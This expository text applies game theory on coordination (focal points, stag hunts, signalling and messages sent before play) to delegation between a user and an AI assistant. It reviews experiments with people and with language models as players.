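A third layout would help the players match sooner on average. *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?* (Goyal and Janssen, 1996) describes Haller and Crawford's strategy for that case. Both players choose at random on the first job. If they mismatch, each rules out the two layouts they chose. This leaves the same third layout, so they are certain to match on the second job. They match on the first job with probability 1/3, so the expected number of jobs needed to match is $\tfrac13 \cdot 1 + \tfrac23 \cdot 2 = \tfrac53$.

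These calculations assume that nothing distinguishes the two players, so both must follow the same rule, but a user and an assistant do differ. If both know that the assistant switches after a mismatch and the user doesn't, they match by the second job at the latest and after 1.5 jobs on average. But the opposite rule would work just as well, so they need to agree on which of them adapts. Goyal and Janssen point out that two players can go on mismatching indefinitely while each reasonably expects the other to switch next time.

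Their main objection is that players who have matched once can still mismatch later. With two options, players can stay matched by repeating the successful choice or by alternating in step. Both rules are optimal, but a player who repeats will mismatch with one who alternates. More generally, any finite history fits many rules. If the woman and the assistant have both filed by date in January, the precedent could be "by date", "by date for this auditor" or "by date this time and by supplier next time". Goyal and Janssen conclude that players need some existing convention to learn a new one.

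Bhaskar (1997), in *Breaking the Symmetry*, finds a similar regress in repeated games where the players must do different things. They choose at random until their actions happen to differ, then follow a rule that turns that first success into a lasting pattern. When their interests coincide completely, several such rules are equally good, so choosing one is a new coordination problem, but there is often a single best rule if their interests conflict slightly.

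The regress is logically sound, but "do the same again" stands out so strongly among the possible rules that few pairs will get stuck in it. Complexity is a bigger practical obstacle. *An Experimental Investigation of Optimal Learning in Coordination Games* (2000) reports that people learned optimally when the task was mentally undemanding and gave them little information. They learned less well when the task was harder or included irrelevant information, and they did not always use the best strategy even when there was only one. A user whose jobs all differ a little faces a harder task, because she has to decide which earlier job counts as the same.

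### Instructions that already have a meaning

Most users can avoid this problem by writing "file by date". The message helps only if both sides interpret it the same way, and *Universal Communication via Robust Coordination* (Leshno and Sudan, 2013) treats reaching a common interpretation as a repeated coordination game of its own.

David Lewis gave the basic model, the signalling game. A sender knows something that the receiver doesn't and chooses a message. The receiver sees only the message and chooses an action, and both gain if the action suits what the sender knew. In an assistance game, the woman is the sender, $\theta$ is what she knows, and her instruction is the message.

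Suppose a user wants old files moved to storage half the time and deleted the other half, and she tells the assistant which by writing either "archive" or "clear out". As with the red and blue buttons, two opposite codes work equally well. "Archive" could mean storage and "clear out" deletion, or the reverse, as long as she and the assistant use the same code.

Ignoring the messages is an equilibrium too. If the assistant moves the files whatever she writes, she gains nothing by choosing her words carefully, and if she chooses her words at random, the assistant gains nothing by reading them. They succeed half the time, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

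With two equally likely goals, this equilibrium is fragile. Suppose by chance she writes "archive" for 55% of moves and 45% of deletions. An assistant that moves files on "archive" and deletes them on "clear out" now succeeds 55% of the time instead of 50%. As the assistant starts to do this, she gains by using the words more consistently, which gives it more reason to act on them. Players who gradually do more of whatever has worked better will therefore usually end up with one of the two working codes.

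Such learning can stall when the goals are not equally likely. If she wants files moved 80% of the time, an assistant that ignores her words and always moves them is right 80% of the time. With the same slight difference in wording, "clear out" would still mean moving in about 77% of cases, so the assistant does best to keep moving the files. Her words then have no effect, and she has no reason to use them more carefully. The assistant does better to delete on "clear out" only if she is more than four times as likely to say it when she wants files deleted as when she wants them moved.

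With three goals, learning can stall even when all are equally likely. Suppose a user may want files moved, compressed or deleted, and has the words "archive", "clear out" and "purge". She uses "archive" for both moving and compressing, and either of the other two words for deleting. The assistant deletes when she uses either of those two, and guesses between moving and compressing when she says "archive". They succeed two times in three. If she tries "purge" for compressing, she loses the files. If the assistant tries compressing on "purge", it is usually wrong, because she nearly always means deletion. They would do better only if both changed together. The philosophers Simon Huttegger and Brian Skyrms have studied when simple learning ends in such partly informative states.

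An assistant trained on human writing starts with a vast record of how people use "archive", rather than with random messages. The woman has such a record too, so the ordinary meaning is the focal one. Myerson, in *Focal coordination and language in human evolution*, states that players may come to expect an equilibrium simply because something has drawn their attention to it. A shared language also lets them escape a bad code, because the assistant can ask whether she wants the files compressed.

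The ordinary meaning of an instruction doesn't settle details the instruction leaves out. "File by date" could mean the invoice date or the payment date, and the assistant may have to choose without asking. It then matters whether the same reading seems obvious to both the human and the assistant.

### Whether language models find the same focal points

Ballestero and colleagues gave their twelve questions to sixteen language models as well, asking each model each question 50 times under each condition. They also added a condition that rewarded players for giving different answers. These are the average agreement rates:

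| Reward | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (free picking) | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| For the same answer | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| For different answers | 4% | 27% | 8% |

Copies of one model agree so often mainly because they have the same habits, but they also respond to being rewarded for matching. The models gave the number 1 about 6% of the time when picking freely and 79% of the time when trying to match. Their choice of letter also shifted towards "e", the most common letter in English text. However, three of the sixteen models agreed with their own copies less often when rewarded for matching than when picking freely.

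The same similarity makes it harder for two players to divide work. Two copies told to choose different files will pick the same one more often than two people would. The models could list plenty of valid answers, so a lack of alternatives does not explain this. Raising the randomness of their output narrowed the gap but did not close it.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions from an earlier experiment with about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The set has fourteen questions for each city, and the three tasks are to pick an option, guess what a partner picked, or coordinate with a partner. The models saw each question 90 times, in three different orders. The score is the agreement rate multiplied by the number of options, so random choice gives 1, and perfect agreement on a question with five options gives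 5.

On the coordination task in Amsterdam, people scored 1.85, a group of Llama models 2.24 and a group of Qwen models 1.92. In Nottingham, the scores were 2.18, 2.50 and 2.14. When Aharon and colleagues pooled models from different families, people in Nottingham clearly did better than the models. Longer reasoning did not help. With more reasoning, one model often produced elaborate arguments and then took the first option on the list, although the order was random.

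A high score shows only that players agree with others of their own kind. In one Nottingham question, the options were Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People trying to coordinate mostly chose Florida and scored 2.88. Models told to choose the most distinctive option scored 2.86, but nearly always chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States. Among the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people who had to guess a partner's choice favoured 2000, while models frequently chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. When choosing between several prizes, people settled on money and models on chocolate.

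### A person paired with a model

Aharon and colleagues also mixed people's answers with those of one model, GPT-oss-120B. On the coordination task, the mixed group scored about 1.31 in both Amsterdam and Nottingham, which was 0.54 less than people alone in Amsterdam and 0.87 less in Nottingham. If half the answers came from people and half from the model, then half of all pairs were a person and the model, a quarter were two people, and a quarter were two copies of the model. Even if the copies agreed with each other no more than chance, the mixed pairs would have scored at most about 1.2 in Amsterdam and 1.0 in Nottingham, hardly better than two players choosing at random.

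The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, because it was told that its partner was another language model. When it was told instead that its partner was a person from the same city, and was asked for a choice that such a person would like, the shortfall shrank to 0.09 in Amsterdam and 0.49 in Nottingham. The new instructions both changed the partner's identity and hinted at local preferences, so it is unclear which change the model needed. Ballestero and colleagues changed only the description of the partner. Models told that they were playing with "another person" mentioned people more in their reasoning, but their agreement with their own copies barely changed. That measure does not show whether their answers moved closer to people's.

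Mixed pairs do better when both sides can see the same strong cue. In another of Aharon and colleagues' tests, two players each assign every disc on a board to one player or the other. If they agree on a disc, the chosen player gets its value, and if not, both lose a fifth of it. Two people earned about 51 between them. GPT-oss-120B and people whose choices came from an earlier study earned about 61 between them. A simple program that gave each disc to the nearest player did better, with 66 or 76 depending on which side it played. Distance on a board evidently stands out to both people and models, and it doesn't depend on local culture.

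Results for the open-ended questions fall between these. Based on the most common answers that Ballestero and colleagues list for each group, a person and a model would match about 30% of the time, even though neither was trying to match the other. That is roughly how often two people match, and less than half the rate for two copies of a model. People and models had the same most common matching answer on only four of the twelve questions (blue, rose, pizza and honesty). When asked for a car maker, people said Ford and models said Toyota, and when asked for a month, people said November and models said January.

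These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so their answers may have changed since, but the lists show how much it could help if one side adapts. A person who always gave the models' most common answer would match a randomly drawn model about 64% of the time. A model that always gave people's most common answer would match a randomly drawn person about 49% of the time. The person gains more by adapting because the models' answers are more concentrated. If both adapted at once, the person would say Toyota and the model Ford, and they would match only on the four questions where they already agreed.

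## What pairs of people do in coordination experiments

When one convention is better for both players than another, each still has to trust the other to choose it. Since about 1990, economists have studied this problem in the laboratory, with real money at stake. The results differ sharply between pairs that stay together, people who change partners after every round, and large groups. A user and her assistant are usually a fixed pair.

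### Fixed pairs, changing partners and large groups

The best-known early experiment is in van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). Each person chose an effort level from 1 to 7. Everyone earned 20 cents for each unit of the lowest effort in the group and paid 10 cents for each unit of their own. Economists call this a weak-link game because, as on a production line, the slowest worker sets the pace. It is a strict equilibrium for everyone to choose the same effort level, whatever that level is, and everyone earns most if all choose 7.

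Large groups always drifted towards the lowest effort, while most fixed pairs reached the highest. People who played in pairs but changed partners fell in between, with no clear drift in either direction.

The payoffs explain part of this. An extra unit of effort costs 10 cents and brings in 20 if everyone else goes at least as high, so it is worthwhile if the chance of that is above 50%. A single partner must therefore be more than 50% likely to go that high, while fifteen others who choose independently must each be more than 95% likely to. All the equilibria are strict, so theories that discard only fragile equilibria cannot rule any of them out. Crawford (1991) makes this point in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* and explains the pattern by how people adapt to one another.

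Fixed pairs did much better than players who changed partners, even though the payoffs were the same. This is probably because teaching a partner is more worthwhile when a player will meet that partner again. Suppose the woman in Version 2 is stuck at "dictate and literal" and hands over a job anyway. She gets −12 instead of 8, a loss of 20. If the assistant interprets her intent from then on, she gains 2 on every later job and recovers the loss after ten. In Version 1 she would lose 8 and recover it after four jobs. If she met a new partner each time, she would take the whole loss, and most of the benefit would go to other people.

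Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, pooled eight earlier experiments on stag hunts and found a trace of this effect even among people who changed partners. Among games with a critical belief of 80%, people chose the better action more often when they could expect to meet the same partner more times.

A fixed pair may also do better if it learns slowly. *Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination* (2026) simulates two players who repeat a stag hunt without knowing the payoffs. Hunting hares always gives the same reward, and hunting the stag gives a reward only if both players do it. At first each chooses at random, so they hunt the stag together in only a quarter of rounds. When the stag was worth four times as much as a hare, fast learners settled on hunting the stag about half the time. Pairs that learned at a tenth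 of that speed did so about 90% of the time, because they kept trying both actions for longer.

### When the two criteria conflict

In most stag hunt experiments, the better equilibrium is not risk-dominant, so the two criteria make opposite predictions. *Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992) used a game in which the safe action earned 800 points whatever the partner did. The risky action earned 1,000 if both players chose it and nothing if only one did, so its critical belief was 80%. Thirty people played 22 rounds and met each of the others twice. Without messages, no pair reached the better equilibrium in the last eleven rounds. The same economists had found frequent coordination failures in an experiment published in 1990.

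Schmidt, Shupp, Walker and Ostrom (2003) came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that players chose the payoff-dominant strategy "more often than not" and took this as support for Harsanyi and Selten's original view. But their games required less trust, with critical beliefs of 75% or 50%.

The pooled data cover 970 people, none of whom kept the same partner throughout. In games where the better equilibrium was not the risk-dominant one, about 63% of people chose the better action in the first round and about 46% in the eighth, the last round that all the experiments share. In games where the better equilibrium was also risk-dominant, the shares were 91% and 96%, though only 106 people played these games.

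Dal Bó and colleagues ran a new experiment with 70 students at Brown University to compare more payoffs under the same conditions. In each of 15 rounds, a student played sixteen stag hunts at once with a partner she would never meet again. Two stag hunters always got 90 points each, and two hare hunters got 60 each. The games differed in the payoffs for hunting stag alone and for hunting hare while the partner hunted stag.

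The table shows seven of the sixteen games. The basin of attraction of the better action is the highest probability of a mismatch at which that action is still worth taking, which equals one minus the critical belief. In these symmetric games, the better equilibrium is risk-dominant if this basin is larger than one half.

| Payoff for stag alone | Payoff for hare against stag | Basin of the better action | Chose it in round 1 | Chose it in round 15 |
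|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85 | 0.09 | 40% | 9% |
| 40 | 85 | 0.20 | 60% | 50% |
| 10 | 65 | 0.33 | 44% | 10% |
| 30 | 65 | 0.45 | 56% | 36% |
| 20 | 45 | 0.53 | 59% | 40% |
| 30 | 45 | 0.60 | 74% | 80% |
| 40 | 25 | 0.76 | 84% | 97% |

Across the eight games in which the criteria conflict, the average share choosing the better action fell from 48% to 22%. Across the other eight, it rose from 74% to 80%. Payoff dominance is therefore a poor general predictor. Risk dominance is a much better one, but it is sometimes wrong. Most people ended up with the safe action in the game with a basin of 0.53, and half the players still took the risky action in the game with a basin of 0.20. Overall, the size of the basin had little effect below one half and a large effect above it.

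People made these cautious choices because they doubted their partner, not because they disliked gambling. Another 70 people played for points that each added one percentage point to their chance of winning $35. Under this rule, someone who dislikes risk has no reason to prefer a safe number of points, because points only change the chance of winning a single prize. By the last round, this group's choices did not differ significantly from the first group's.

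Whether people played a game alone or alongside others mattered more. When 68 people played just one of the games, with a basin of 0.38, the share choosing the better action rose to a high level. When the same game was one of sixteen on the screen, only 20% chose that action in the last round. Dal Bó and colleagues suspected that sixteen games were too much to think about, but making the single game more complex by adding three actions made little difference. They also found that people were more willing to choose the better action in the first round when the neighbouring games favoured it. A user gives her assistant many kinds of job, so caution she learns on the risky ones may spread to jobs that are safe to hand over.

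Variety does not always hurt. Brown notes that players coordinated on the better equilibrium unusually often in an experiment by Rankin and colleagues (2000) that changed the payoffs every round.

### The cost of a wrong reply

Two games can have the same critical belief and still differ in how much a player loses by choosing wrongly. Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck (2001) compared three stag hunts with a critical belief of 80%. In all three, players who both hunted stag got 45 each, and a player who hunted stag alone got nothing. The shares below come from the data that Dal Bó and colleagues pooled, and the last row includes people from a later experiment with the same payoffs.

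| Loss from leaving the better equilibrium alone | Loss from leaving the worse one alone | Payoff when both hunt hares | Hunted the stag in round 1 | Hunted the stag in round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 40 | 53% | 31% |
| 5 | 20 | 20 | 70% | 55% |
| 3 | 12 | 12 | 75% | 71% |

In every game, fewer than 80% of people hunted the stag at the start, so hunting hares was the better choice. People moved towards it faster when the wrong choice reduced their payoff more, as log-linear learning predicts. Risk dominance doesn't account for this difference in speed, because it ranks the equilibria the same way when all the losses are multiplied by the same number.

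The better equilibrium was worth only 5 more than the worse one in the first row, but 25 more in the second and 33 more in the third, which weakens the comparison. Some people may have kept hunting the stag because they had more to gain.

Goeree and Holt (2005) varied the cost of effort in games with randomly matched players. Higher costs led people to choose lower effort, although every common effort level remained an equilibrium. The game's potential predicts this. Suppose two players each gain one unit per unit of the lower of their two efforts and pay $c$ per unit of their own effort. The potential at a common effort $e$ is then $e(1-2c)$, which is largest at the highest possible effort when $c$ is below one half and at the lowest possible effort when $c$ is above one half.

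### How much the first round decides

In some games, the first round largely determines where a group ends up. *Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1991) describes games that reward people for choosing close to their group's median. In all twelve trials of these games, large groups stayed almost exactly at their first median, although that median differed between groups and was usually not the best one.

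Groups that play the same stag hunt can also end up behaving very differently. In the game in the middle row of the last table, the share hunting the stag in round 8 ranged from 13% to 88% across sessions. In a game from the Brown University experiment, one session ended with more than 90% hunting the stag and another with less than 20%, even though the better equilibrium was risk-dominant.

Al-Ubaydli points out that a lasting trait of the group could produce the same pattern as early luck. Cautious people will choose the safe action in the first round and in every later one, even if the first round has no effect on the rest. The same doubt applies to a user who has dictated every step for years. A few bad handovers may have put her off delegating, or she might have dictated anyway.

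If people mainly respond to what they have seen, the better action should spread when its first-round share is above the critical belief and shrink when it is below. This rule correctly predicts the direction of change in 13 of the 16 games at Brown University. Risk dominance, which ignores the first round, correctly predicts 14. Averaged over sessions, early play therefore adds little to what can be predicted from the payoffs. It is more useful when the critical belief is exactly one half, because risk dominance then makes no prediction. In the earlier experiments, 90 people played such games, and the share choosing the better action rose from 69% in the first round to 90% by the eighth.

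Paying to take part can change what people expect at the start. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) reviews a 1993 experiment in which people bid to play a median game. Groups then moved strongly towards the best equilibrium, which never happened without the auction. Someone who has paid a high price presumably aims to earn it back, and the other players can work this out. But an auction may also select the most optimistic people. A 1996 experiment changed the payoffs so that a group could make money only by coordinating on a high number. Groups moved towards better equilibria when everyone knew that everyone faced the new payoffs.

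### Messages before play

The experiment in which no pairs succeeded without messages also included versions where players could announce their intentions. In the last eleven rounds, 53% of pairs reached the better equilibrium when one player sent a message, and 90% did when both players sent one.

Those payoffs gave players no reason to mislead each other, because a player who planned to play safe got 800 whatever the partner did. Aumann's doubt concerns games in which even a player who plans to play safe gains if the partner takes the risk. Clark and colleagues compared both kinds of game with 160 people in Manchester, who met a new partner in each of ten rounds. In half of the sessions, both players announced their intentions at the same time before choosing. In the game that meets Aumann's condition, a player who chose the safe action got 700 if the partner also chose it and 900 if the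 partner took the risk.

| Experiment | Meets Aumann's condition | Who sends a message | Better equilibrium without messages | Better equilibrium with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | No | One player | 0% | 53% |
| Cooper and colleagues | No | Both | 0% | 90% |
| Clark and colleagues | No | Both | 2% | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues | Yes | Both | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Charness | Yes | One player | 13–21% | 86% |

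People in Manchester made similar announcements in both games. About two thirds announced the risky action in the first round, and 88% did from the fourth round on. But when both players had announced the risky action, more than 96% of choices followed the announcement in the ordinary game, compared with fewer than half in Aumann's game.

Messages did some harm in Aumann's game. Mismatches rose from 27% to 47% of outcomes, because some people trusted an announcement and others did not. These shares and the payoffs imply that average earnings fell from about 649 points to 638. In the ordinary game, messages raised average earnings from about 684 points to 886.

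Charness found a much larger effect in Barcelona, where one player in each pair marked an intended action on a slip of paper. All three of his stag hunts meet Aumann's condition, with critical beliefs of about 67%, 86% and 88%. Senders announced the risky action 95% of the time, and both players then usually took it. The success rate was nearly the same in all three games.

Charness used a prisoner's dilemma, in which a player always earns more by defecting, to test whether people simply felt bound by what they had written. Senders promised to cooperate 79% of the time, but only 12% of those who promised did so, and receivers rarely believed them. So people were willing to write something untrue when they could earn more by doing so. In the stag hunt, a sender who expects her partner to believe her earns the most by keeping her word, and most senders kept theirs.

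Charness also tested Farrell's suggestion that the order of decisions matters by having some senders choose their action before writing the message. Behaviour then became unpredictable, and the results were not dramatically different from those without messages. Aumann's argument has the same logic in either order, so people evidently treat a statement of intent differently once the choice behind it is fixed. Users may therefore give a trained assistant's promises less weight than a colleague's.

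It is unclear why the results in Manchester and Barcelona differed so much. The riskiest game in Barcelona had the same critical belief as Aumann's game in Manchester, so the amount of trust required does not explain the difference. Only one player sent a message in Barcelona, which avoids conflicting announcements, but in the game that Cooper and colleagues used, messages from both players worked better than a message from one. In the same study's games with an extra, cooperative strategy, one-way messages helped, while two-way messages did not always reduce failures. The remaining differences are that people in Barcelona wrote by hand and met some partners more than once, while those in Manchester used computers and met only strangers.

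Messages also help when players disagree about which equilibrium is best. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989) found in *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game* that messages significantly increased the share of pairs that reached an equilibrium.

Aumann was right that his condition can make promises less reliable, but wrong that people will therefore ignore them. A game like Version 1 is closer to the ordinary game in Manchester, because a player has no reason to make a false promise. Messages in the Manchester game raised how often pairs reached the better equilibrium from almost never to 70% of the time.

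### The full Harsanyi–Selten procedure

These experiments test the two criteria separately. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) applied a slightly modified version of Harsanyi and Selten's whole procedure to a large sample of games and compared its predictions with people's choices. In each game, two players each pick a number from a range. They usually earn points according to the number they pick, and may earn a bonus that depends on both choices. For example, one rule gives both players a bonus if their numbers match, and another rewards a player for picking a number exactly two below the other player's.

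Manning and Horton drew 1,500 games at random from 883,320 possible games. The procedure produced a prediction for 1,487 of them. After exclusions, the sample was 4,249 people, who each played one game once, with about three people per game.

The study used the procedure as a benchmark for simulated players, which Manning and Horton built by instructing the language model GPT-4o to reason at different depths, as in level-$k$ theory. On average, the simulated players gave people's actual choices 1.38 times as much probability as the procedure did, and 1.22 times as much as a uniform guess, which treats every number as equally likely. The procedure therefore gave people's choices about 12% less probability, on average, than a uniform guess did.

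The scoring method partly explains this poor result. Manning and Horton assumed that people act as predicted 80% of the time and choose at random otherwise. If a game has ten options and the procedure predicts a single number, that number gets a probability of 82% and each of the others gets 2%. To score as well as a uniform guess, the procedure must then predict the right number about 43% of the time, although a number picked at random would be right only 10% of the time.

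Many of the games are also poor tests of equilibrium selection. Some put the players in direct competition, and 467 of the games had only one symmetric equilibrium, so the procedure had nothing to select. The players also had no chance to learn. The result is good evidence that Harsanyi and Selten's theory does not describe how strangers behave in an unfamiliar game, but we can infer little from it about where a pair ends up after many rounds.

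A cognitive hierarchy model, a simpler model of reasoning in which each player responds to a mixture of less sophisticated players, did worse than the procedure when Manning and Horton set its one free parameter to a standard value from earlier research.

### From the laboratory to working with an assistant

Dal Bó and colleagues left out experiments with fixed pairs, so their figures probably understate what a user and an assistant could achieve over time. But the figures may overstate it because the stakes were small. Participants earned about £8 on average in Manchester and about $34 at Brown University, while a misread instruction at work can cost far more. If the results of Battalio and colleagues carry over, users facing larger losses will move more quickly towards whatever has worked so far, which helps only if the first few handovers go well.

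Players in most of these experiments also saw the payoffs on a screen or sheet. A new user does not know how much a successful handover would help or how bad a misreading would be, and she can learn about handovers only by trying them. The longest of the pooled experiments lasted 75 rounds. A user who gives her assistant twenty jobs a day would pass that number within four days.

The most serious difference is that nearly all these games are symmetric. In Version 2, handing over has a basin of 1/3 for the woman, and interpreting has a basin of 5/9 for the assistant. No experiment described here has that combination, but the students at Brown University played two symmetric games, one with a basin of 1/3 and one with a basin of 5/9. In the first round, 44% chose the better action in the game with the smaller basin, and 73% did in the other. If two people took the two roles in Version 2 and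 behaved like those students, they would reach the better pattern in about 32% of first encounters and the worse one in about 15%. They would mismatch in the remaining 53%, mostly because the woman dictated to a partner who was ready to interpret.

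## Experiments with a machine as one of the players

In the experiments with pairs of people, everyone knew that their partner was a person. People may expect something different from a machine, and a machine may choose differently from a person. Researchers have measured both the expectations and the choices, mostly in separate studies and often in single-round games. These measurements are not enough to determine where a person and a machine end up after many rounds, because each side's choices change what the other sees.

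### What people expect when a machine chooses

*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment with 3,552 people. Of these, 2,905 played five short games for money, and the other 647 tried to tell the machine's choices from people's. In some cases, a January 2023 version of ChatGPT chose for the partner, who still received the payoff. When the rules disclosed this, each player made one choice for when the partner decided personally and another for when ChatGPT decided.

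In one of the games, a stag hunt, each player got 8 units if both hunted the stag and 4 if neither did. A player who hunted the stag alone got 1, and the other got 5. People hunted the stag 76% of the time when a person made the other player's choice and 70% of the time when ChatGPT made it.

We can roughly infer players' beliefs from their choices and the payoffs. If the other player hunts the stag with probability $p$, hunting the stag is worth $8p + (1-p)$ and hunting hares is worth $5p + 4(1-p)$, so hunting the stag is better when $p$ is above 1/2. If players cared only about their own payoffs, then about 76% thought a person was more likely than not to hunt the stag, and about 70% thought the same of ChatGPT. We don't know how sure they were. In the handover example, the woman needs a belief of 4/9 to hand over in Version 1 and 2/3 in Version 2. If people's beliefs about ChatGPT carried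 over to her assistant, at least 70% of users would hand over in Version 1 and at most 70% would in Version 2.

The six-point gap may not be entirely due to beliefs, however. Hunting the stag also helps the partner, whatever the partner does. A player who gives the partner's payoff a fifth of the weight of her own will hunt the stag once $p$ is above 39%. Participants said they cared less about equality when a machine chose for the other person (2.99 on a scale from 0 to 4, against 3.26), although a person received the money either way. They also rated AI as slightly less trustworthy and cooperative than people (2.08 against 2.25). Weaker goodwill and lower expectations would both reduce stag hunting, and this game cannot separate their effects.

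ChatGPT in fact always hunted the stag, so the 30% of people who hunted hares against it each earned 3 units less than if they had hunted the stag. Even so, pairs that included ChatGPT did better than pairs of people. The shares above imply that a person and ChatGPT hunted the stag together 70% of the time and two people about 58% of the time, which gives an average payoff per player of about 6.5 with ChatGPT and 5.9 without it. Nearly all of the gain went to the person facing ChatGPT, who averaged 7.1.

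A preprint of the same study, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), reports a payoff loss of 7.4% in the stag hunt, which seems to contradict this. That figure comes from a simulation in which two people play each other and both choose as they did when playing with ChatGPT. It measures only the payoff lost through the extra caution and leaves out ChatGPT's own choices.

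In the matching game, players chose one of five planets and got 5 units each if they chose the same one and 2 each if not. In the treatment where ChatGPT took over at random and knew nothing about the person it acted for, 64% of people chose the most common planet when their partner was human and 57% did when it was ChatGPT. ChatGPT rarely chose that planet, so pairs that included it earned less. People were too cautious about ChatGPT in the stag hunt, but trusting it more would not have helped in the matching game, where they needed to know which planet it tended to pick.

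Nearly half of the participants had used ChatGPT before, and their cautious reactions caused losses about as large as other people's. Losses were larger among those who found AI hard to predict. In some treatments, ChatGPT based its choices on the answers that the person it acted for had given to seven personality questions. Other players knew this but behaved much as they did when ChatGPT had no such answers.

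### When people do not know whether a machine is involved

Dvorak and colleagues also let some participants secretly delegate their decisions to ChatGPT. Their partners made much the same choices as they did with a person, even though participants expected others to delegate often. An index of how far those choices supported good payoffs was no lower (0.71, against 0.69 with a known human partner).

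These results don't show that uncertainty removes distrust, because participants secretly delegated only 28% of their stag hunt decisions. If the others had guessed this rate correctly and mixed their two ways of playing in proportion, stag hunting would have fallen from 76% to about 74%, a change that is easy to miss.

A more recent experiment, reported in *Cooperation and coordination when others may use AI* (Atella-Suri and Kube, 2026), did find an effect. It tested 241 people at the University of Bonn in April 2026. Groups of four played one round of a weakest-link game like that of van Huyck and colleagues. Each person had 20 hours to keep or give to a shared project. Each hour kept earned one coin, and each hour of the group's lowest contribution earned every member 1.6 coins.

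In one condition, nobody could use AI and everyone knew it. In another, participants could not use AI themselves but knew that some of the others might.

| | Nobody may use AI | Others may use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hours given to the project | 12.6 | 10.4 |
| Hours expected from the others | 11.4 | 9.4 |
| Share who give more when the others' lowest effort is higher | 85% | 86% |

The last row comes from a second task, in which participants said how much they would give for each possible lowest effort among the others. These answers hardly differed, so people were about as willing as before to follow a hard-working group. But they had become less confident that they were in one. This separates beliefs from goodwill better than the stag hunt with ChatGPT does.

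Atella-Suri and Kube had predicted the opposite, because they thought AI would help people see that high effort was best for all. But even when the best equilibrium is obvious, an extra hour raises a player's expected payoff only if the chance that all three others choose at least as many hours is above 62.5%. If the three choose independently, each must be more than 85% likely to do so, and a little doubt about each is enough to bring the chance below that.

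The doubt was also reasonable, because the two models that Atella-Suri and Kube tested usually gave opposite advice. Asked about the decision 100 times each, ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended giving no hours in 81 answers, and Gemini 3 Fast recommended giving all 20 hours in 95. A group whose members all followed the same model would mostly have coordinated, on the worst equilibrium with ChatGPT and on the best with Gemini. In a mixed group, a member who followed Gemini's usual advice would have ended up with nothing, while one who followed ChatGPT's would have kept 20 coins.

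The experiment needs repeating, because it had only about 80 people in each condition and the result went against the prediction. The comparison may also exaggerate the effect of AI, because a ban that applies to everyone could itself bring a group together. Participants under the ban did feel closer to their group. Outside the laboratory, people seldom face such a ban, and they are seldom reminded just before they choose that others may be using AI.

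### Credit for reasoning

People expect different things from a machine in different games. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played a guessing game in groups of three. Each player chose a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever was closest to two thirds of the average won £3. A player who expects the others to choose at random should guess well below 50. A player who expects the others to work this out should guess lower still, and repeating this reasoning leads to 0, the equilibrium.

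The students chose 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. Most of the drop came from more students choosing 0, mainly those who had shown strong strategic reasoning in other tasks. Those who chose 0 cited the models' ability to reason and, to the researchers' surprise, the models' inclination to cooperate.

Both models had chosen 50. Any number below 50 beat them, so students who overestimated the models lost nothing by it. The students always played against each other and predicted each other's choices before they played against the models, so some of the drop from 29 to 23 may come from having thought about the game for longer.

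Confidence in a machine's reasoning matters less in a stag hunt than in the guessing game. Better reasoning leads towards the guessing game's only equilibrium, but a stag hunt has two equilibria, and even flawless reasoning does not by itself select the better one. Believing that the assistant is cooperative would help a user more, but the evidence on whether people believe this is mixed. Some of these students mentioned the models' cooperativeness, whereas Dvorak's participants rated AI as less cooperative than people. Both groups were judging models from 2023.

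### What language models choose

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, most of them repeated for ten rounds. Two of the games were stag hunts. In the standard one, two stag hunters get 4 each, two hare hunters get 2 each, and a lone stag hunter gets nothing while the partner gets 3. The critical belief for hunting the stag is therefore 2/3. In the riskier version, the corresponding payoffs are 5, 3, 0 and 4, and the critical belief is 3/4. Hunting hares is risk-dominant in both, as dictating is in Version 2.

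Affonso does not report how often the models hunted the stag in these two games. The published measure is a coordination rate, the share of rounds in which both players made the same choice, averaged over six games. It lies between 62% and 85% for every model, and Affonso takes this as evidence that models have converged. However, two models would score 100% whether they both always hunted hares or both always hunted the stag. The average also includes matching pennies, in which one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they don't. Similar coordination rates are therefore not evidence that the models favour the same equilibrium.

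In another set of ten games, mainly prisoner's dilemmas and games about contributing to a common fund, the models' share of cooperative choices ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The share also changed between generations. It fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's small models, and rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 to 57% for Gemini 3 among Google's Flash models.

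These rates do not carry over directly to the handover example. Defecting always yields a higher payoff in a single round of a prisoner's dilemma, so a model may rarely cooperate even if it does not doubt its partner. The comparison is also uneven, because Claude Opus 4.6 and the other frontier models played only against fixed programs, while the cheaper models also played against one another. Still, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 100% of first rounds and GPT-5 Nano in 2.4%, a gap that different opponents can hardly explain. Users may need to relearn what to expect from an assistant after an update.

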